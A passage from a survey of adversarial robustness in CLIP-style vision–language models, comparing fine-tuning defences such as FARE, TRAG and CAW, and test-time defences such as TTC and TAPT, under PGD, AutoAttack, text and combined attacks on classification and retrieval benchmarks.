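AGFT comes second in classification but second to last in both LLaVA tasks. Of the seven methods, FARE, QT-AFT and TRAG penalise moving the image embedding away from its original position, and they score at least 70 on captions. The other four, including AGFT, have no such penalty and score at most 42. AGFT shifts the embeddings a lot, which does little harm when CLIP picks from a list of class names, but LLaVA's language model was trained on the original vectors and has no such list to choose from.

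TRAG has the best results in this table, though its lead over FARE in question answering is only 0.6 points. On clean images, QT-AFT beat TRAG on both captioning datasets, and FARE beat TRAG on Flickr30k. The clean COCO scores were 117.9 for QT-AFT, 116.2 for TRAG and 115.7 for FARE. This study's scores are higher than those of Schlarmann and colleagues for the same kind of encoder, both with and without an attack, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

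Cui and colleagues tested image–text retrieval with models fine-tuned on CC3M's web images and captions. Image-to-text retrieval means finding a caption that belongs to a given image, and text-to-image means finding the image for a given caption. The Flickr30k test has 1,000 images with five captions each, so a random choice is correct about once in a thousand tries. The table shows how often the top-ranked result was correct for CLIP ViT-B/16, on clean images and under PGD at 2/255.

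| Method | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 82.6% / 0.3% | 62.1% / 0.2% |
| TeCoA | 69.2% / 45.0% | 56.0% / 34.4% |
| PMG-AFT | 76.0% / 54.7% | 59.4% / 42.2% |
| FARE | 78.7% / 52.5% | 61.6% / 39.3% |
| QT-AFT | 80.6% / 55.1% | 64.5% / 44.8% |
| AGFT | 77.2% / 56.8% | 60.7% / 43.0% |
| AdvFLYP | 75.9% / 54.0% | 60.4% / 42.9% |
| TRAG | 81.1% / 58.7% | 65.8% / 46.7% |

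Finding images for captions is the only task here where some robust models beat the original CLIP on clean images. QT-AFT and TRAG did so on both Flickr30k and COCO. On COCO, QT-AFT scored 34.3% and TRAG scored 35.8%, compared with 33.3% for the original. Fine-tuning on image–caption pairs trains the model directly for retrieval, so it can make up for the accuracy usually lost in adversarial training.

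AGFT again does well in image-to-text retrieval with CLIP, ranking second under attack. With CoCa, another image–text model, it scores 58.1%, behind QT-AFT at 65.8% and FARE at 61.6%. Under attack, TRAG keeps 72% of its image-to-text score and 57% of its average classification accuracy with the same encoder. Full captions may be easier to tell apart than class names, but the stronger attacks used in the classification tests could explain the difference equally well.

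## Does the robustness hold against stronger and different attacks?

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because adding another attack can lower it but never raise it. Suppose one attack fools a model on 60 of 100 images and another on 55, with 45 images in common. Together they fool it on 70, so its robust accuracy is at most 30%, compared with the 40% and 45% measured under each attack alone.

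A weak attack can also distort comparisons between methods. PGD relies on the model's gradients, and training sometimes makes those gradients less useful to an attacker without making the model more robust. Such a model does well against PGD but loses its advantage against an attack that searches for adversarial examples differently.

### The same models under several attacks

*Zero-Shot Robustness of Vision Language Models Via Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) reports results for several attacks. Its method, CAW, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss. The first matches the new model's predictions on the attacked image to the original CLIP's predictions on the clean image, with more weight on images where the new model gives the correct class a low probability. The second keeps the new model's features for the attacked image close to the original encoder's features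 for the same attacked image.

The table gives averages over 15 datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, for CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet and attacked at 1/255. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. The CW averages are recalculated from the scores on individual datasets, because the printed averages do not match those scores.

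| Model | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 5.1% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 18.8% | not reported | 20.3% |
| TeCoA | 28.9% | not reported | 27.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 33.2% | 31.8% | 31.6% |
| CAW | 34.9% | 34.2% | 33.5% |

AutoAttack lowers the scores of TeCoA, PMG-AFT and CAW by less than two points and leaves their order unchanged. FARE's score rises, which should not happen if both attacks were run on the same model. Naghavian and Tavassolipour took the figures for earlier methods from the TGA-ZSR paper, and the two FARE results may come from different versions of the model.

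Unmodified CLIP classified 26.1% of STL-10 images correctly under 100 steps of PGD, but only 0.03% under AutoAttack. A likely reason is PGD's step size, which Naghavian and Tavassolipour set equal to the budget. When both are one intensity level, a pixel value that starts at 120 can only become 119, 120 or 121, and PGD can't make finer adjustments however many steps it takes. The versions of PGD in AutoAttack reduce their step size as they run.

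The results for SAFT, Zhang and colleagues' method, depend much more on the attack. Its average robust accuracy on unseen datasets fell by five points from PGD to AutoAttack and was highest under CW, at 37.5%. The lowest accuracy across the attacks is the best estimate of a model's robustness, so SAFT's 7.5-point lead over TGA-ZSR under CW is weak evidence that SAFT is more robust.

Even AutoAttack figures need checking. In the same comparison, PMG-AFT scored 19.2% on ImageNet under AutoAttack but only 15.0% under PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack and should give the lower score. Its AutoAttack scores on car models and scenes, 9.59% and 19.63%, are identical to those in Naghavian and Tavassolipour's table, but that table gives PMG-AFT much higher scores on most other datasets. The row may combine results from two models.

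### Larger budgets and other limits on the change

Models trained against pixel changes of up to 1/255 lose most of their robustness when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet with two PGD steps and attacked it with ten. Raising the attack budget from 1/255 to 4/255 cut average robust accuracy on 16 unseen datasets from 26.5% to 6.5% for TeCoA, from 28.8% to 7.0% for PMG-AFT and from 20.0% to 1.5% for FARE. Training at 4/255 as well recovered only two to four percentage points. The ViT-L/14 models of Schlarmann and colleagues kept about 32% at 4/255, so the drop isn't a general limit, but those models were larger and trained on ImageNet with ten PGD steps.

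At large attack budgets, average accuracy can mask near-total failure on individual datasets. SAFT, trained at 1/255 and attacked at 4/255, averaged 8.7% accuracy. It classified 43.4% of STL-10 images correctly but scored below 3% on nine of the 15 unseen datasets, including those for food, flowers, textures and cars.

The ranking of methods can also change with the budget. CAW led PMG-AFT by 1.7 points under PGD at 1/255, but by only 0.3 points when Naghavian and Tavassolipour averaged over budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, so PMG-AFT must have been ahead, on average, at the two larger budgets.

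Choi and colleagues' attacks on satellite, crop and skin images limited the total length of the change rather than the change to each pixel value. The two limits allow very different changes, so robustness under one does not guarantee robustness under the other.

A mathematical guarantee, or certificate, avoids the problem of untried attacks. The noise and majority vote in Choi and colleagues' method belong to a family of defences, called randomised smoothing, that can provide one. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share *p* of the votes, with *p* above one half, no change can alter the result if its total length is less than

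$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because *p* must be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with high confidence. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the guaranteed length is 0.32. An attack that moves every value of a 224 by 224 pixel image by 2/255 has a length of about 3.0, more than nine times as much. A certificate of this size would therefore not cover the attacks in most of the tests on CLIP.

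### Attacks on one template or on many descriptions

Zhang and colleagues designed SAFT's attack to target several descriptions of a class because many attacks on a single template did not make images less similar to richer descriptions. This finding is about similarity rather than accuracy, so it does not show that existing models look more robust than they are. Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for TeCoA, FARE or other earlier models under the new attack, and such figures would be hard to interpret. The strongest attack targets the class vectors that the classifier uses, so the description-based attack would be the right test for a classifier that uses those descriptions, but not for one that uses the template.

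A model fine-tuned with one prompt template seems to keep most of its robustness when the user changes the wording. In Zhang and colleagues' test of 13 templates, TGA-ZSR averaged 46.8% robust accuracy with its training template and between 43.6% and 46.8% with the others.

### Attacks on captions and on both inputs

In classification, the user normally chooses the class names, so an attacker can't change them. In image–text retrieval, however, outsiders may supply the captions as well as the images. Adversarial fine-tuning usually protects only the image encoder and leaves the text encoder as vulnerable as before.

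Cui and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-B/16 models, fine-tuned on CC3M, on Flickr30k retrieval under three attacks that change text. BERT-Attack changes only the caption, replacing words with alternatives suggested by a language model. Sep-Attack changes the image and the caption separately, and Co-Attack coordinates the two changes. The table shows image-to-text retrieval scores, each the average of how often a correct caption came first and how often one was in the top ten.

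| Method | No attack | Image only, PGD at 2/255 | Text only | Both, separately | Both, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 81.1 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 26.1 | 51.7 |
| PMG-AFT | 85.8 | 69.0 | 47.3 | 31.4 | 58.1 |
| FARE | 87.8 | 68.7 | 53.2 | 33.5 | 55.4 |
| QT-AFT | 88.8 | 70.2 | 51.5 | 33.8 | 58.9 |
| AGFT | 86.7 | 71.7 | 49.8 | 35.0 | 59.0 |
| TRAG | 89.2 | 73.7 | 54.2 | 35.4 | 61.8 |

Changing the captions hurts every method more than changing the images. TRAG loses 15 points under the image attack and 35 under the text attack. However, the text attack is less subtle, because replacing a word can change what a caption means, and the model may then be right to rank it lower.

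Scores are higher under the coordinated attack, Co-Attack, than under the text attack alone. An attacker who can change both inputs could always leave the image untouched, so a well-optimised attack on both should never do less damage than an attack on one under the same limits. Co-Attack must be far from the worst case here, or have worked under tighter limits. The separate attack gives a better idea of how little robustness is left.

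The image encoder still makes some difference when only the text changes. TRAG and FARE keep about 61% of their clean scores under the text attack, compared with 52% for TeCoA. Methods that stay closest to CLIP's original embeddings may leave a larger gap between correct and incorrect captions, so a correct caption can be altered more before it drops in the ranking. Cui and colleagues report no results for unmodified CLIP under these attacks, so it is unclear whether any of the fine-tuning methods helped against them.

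Training the text encoder as well is not an easy remedy, since it made AdvFLYP less robust to image attacks.

### Test-time counterattacks

Some defences work at test time without changing CLIP's weights, so they need no adversarial training and keep what CLIP learned in pretraining. Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattacks (TTC) use CLIP's own image encoder to alter an attacked image so that its embedding moves away from where the attack put it.

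The method starts from an observation about noise. When Xing and colleagues added a little random noise to attacked images, the embeddings moved less than those of clean images did. They call this "false stability" and measure it with the ratio

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

where *f* is the original image encoder, *x* the image as received and *n* the noise. The defence then works as follows:

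1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that move the embedding as far as possible from its position in *x*, while keeping every pixel value within 4/255 of *x*.
4. Average the initial noise and the changes after each step, with weights that grow exponentially, and classify the image with this average change added.

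With the default settings, the weights are about 2% for the initial noise, 12% for the first step and 87% for the second. The counterattack doesn't need the correct label. It uses essentially the same objective as the attack in FARE's training, but the defender runs it on an image that may already be adversarial.

Xing and colleagues' measurements across 16 datasets clearly show false stability. They explain it by arguing that PGD moves the image along the direction where the encoder responds most, while random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. But random noise has a tiny component in any single direction for a clean image too, so this does not explain why adversarial and clean images differ.

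The next table compares TTC with simpler test-time changes and with models fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255. The attack is ten-step PGD, and the figures are averages over 16 datasets.

| Defence | Clean | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Random noise | 61.6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Averaging over flips and crops | 61.8% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
| TTC | 59.8% | 39.2% | 20.6% |
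| TeCoA | 40.3% | 26.5% | 6.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3% | 28.8% | 7.0% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% | 1.5% |

Against attacks at 4/255, TTC takes five steps instead of two, which lowers its clean accuracy to 56.0%. The loss varies by dataset, and on ImageNet clean accuracy falls from 59.7% to 34.0%. A defender also can't know the attack's strength in advance, so Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps.

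TTC looks especially good where fine-tuning does badly. At 1/255 it scored 33.0% on car models and 57.8% on food, against 8.8% and 13.9% for TeCoA. It also improved models already fine-tuned, raising FARE from 20.0% to 33.9% and TeCoA from 26.5% to 29.1%. Xing and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder far less sensitive to small pixel changes, so a counterattack has less effect.

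### An attacker who knows of the defence

These results assume an attacker who knows CLIP's weights but not that the defender will change the image. This favours test-time defences such as TTC, because the attacker optimises against CLIP without accounting for the change TTC makes to the image before classification. An attacker who has a fine-tuned encoder's weights already knows the whole defence.

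With the flips and crops in the table, averaging over nine ordinary views of an image raises robust accuracy from 2.7% to 33.3% without any defence training. PGD tuned its change to one exact view, and shifting the image slightly spoils many such attacks. An attacker who expected the crops could look for a change that works across them.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for a particular defence have defeated test-time defences for ordinary classifiers. They outline such an attack on TTC, in which the attacker includes an approximate counterattack in the loss, but they report no scores for it. The threshold is probably another weakness, because TTC adds only random noise to an attacked image that does not look falsely stable, and random noise alone left robust accuracy at 3.9%. The reported 39.2% was measured against an attacker who did not account for TTC, so it is not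 directly comparable with figures for fine-tuned models.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, change the prompts instead of the image. Test-time adversarial prompt tuning starts from prompt vectors adversarially trained on ImageNet, so unlike TTC it requires some training in advance. For each test image, it makes several randomly altered views and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then takes one training step on the prompts to reduce

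$$L = L_{\text{entropy}} + \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}}$$

The entropy term is small when the average prediction over the views strongly favours one class. The other two terms compare the mean and variance of the image's features at each layer with values precomputed on ImageNet using adversarially and normally trained prompts. TAPT resets the prompts before the next image or batch.

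On 11 datasets, including ImageNet, TAPT improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack by at least 48.9% over the original CLIP. It beat earlier adversarial prompt tuning, which uses the same prompts for every image, by 36.6% with ViT-B/16 and 38.0% with ViT-B/32. AutoAttack is a strong test of a fixed model, but in TAPT's threat model the attacker alters the image before inference and the prompts change afterwards, so the score does not show what would happen if the attacker planned for that change. Some of the gain may come from the random views, since flips and crops alone did well in Xing and colleagues' tests. If an attack worked on most of the views, minimising the entropy could make the model more confident in the wrong class.

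### Conclusions about transfer that survive

Robustness still transfers to unseen datasets under stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, unmodified CLIP is almost always wrong, while TeCoA averages 26.7% accuracy on Naghavian and Tavassolipour's 14 unseen datasets and CAW averages 32.3%. CAW's advantage over TeCoA also supports using the original model as a guide, though CAW's weighting of difficult images may account for part of the gap.

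The evidence that richer text improves robustness is weaker, because the largest gains credited to class descriptions and text-guided attention mostly disappeared under AutoAttack. Schlarmann and colleagues used attacks from AutoAttack to compare TeCoA and FARE, as did Cui and colleagues in most of their comparisons, so those results are less likely to have this problem.

Stronger attacks make it more obvious that the robustness transfers unevenly. The table shows how much of its robust accuracy at 1/255 CAW loses when AutoAttack replaces 100-step PGD.

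| Dataset | PGD | AutoAttack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, everyday objects | 74.8% | 74.3% | 1% |
| Caltech-101, everyday objects | 64.0% | 62.8% | 2% |
| Pet breeds | 43.4% | 41.9% | 4% |
| Food-101, dishes | 22.7% | 20.5% | 10% |
| Flowers | 24.1% | 21.6% | 10% |
| Car models | 14.7% | 12.2% | 17% |
| Aircraft models | 3.5% | 2.5% | 28% |

Under stronger attacks, robust accuracy has the largest relative drop on tasks whose classes differ in fine details, where margins are small. PGD at 1/255 therefore overstates transfer most on the tasks where transfer was already poorest.
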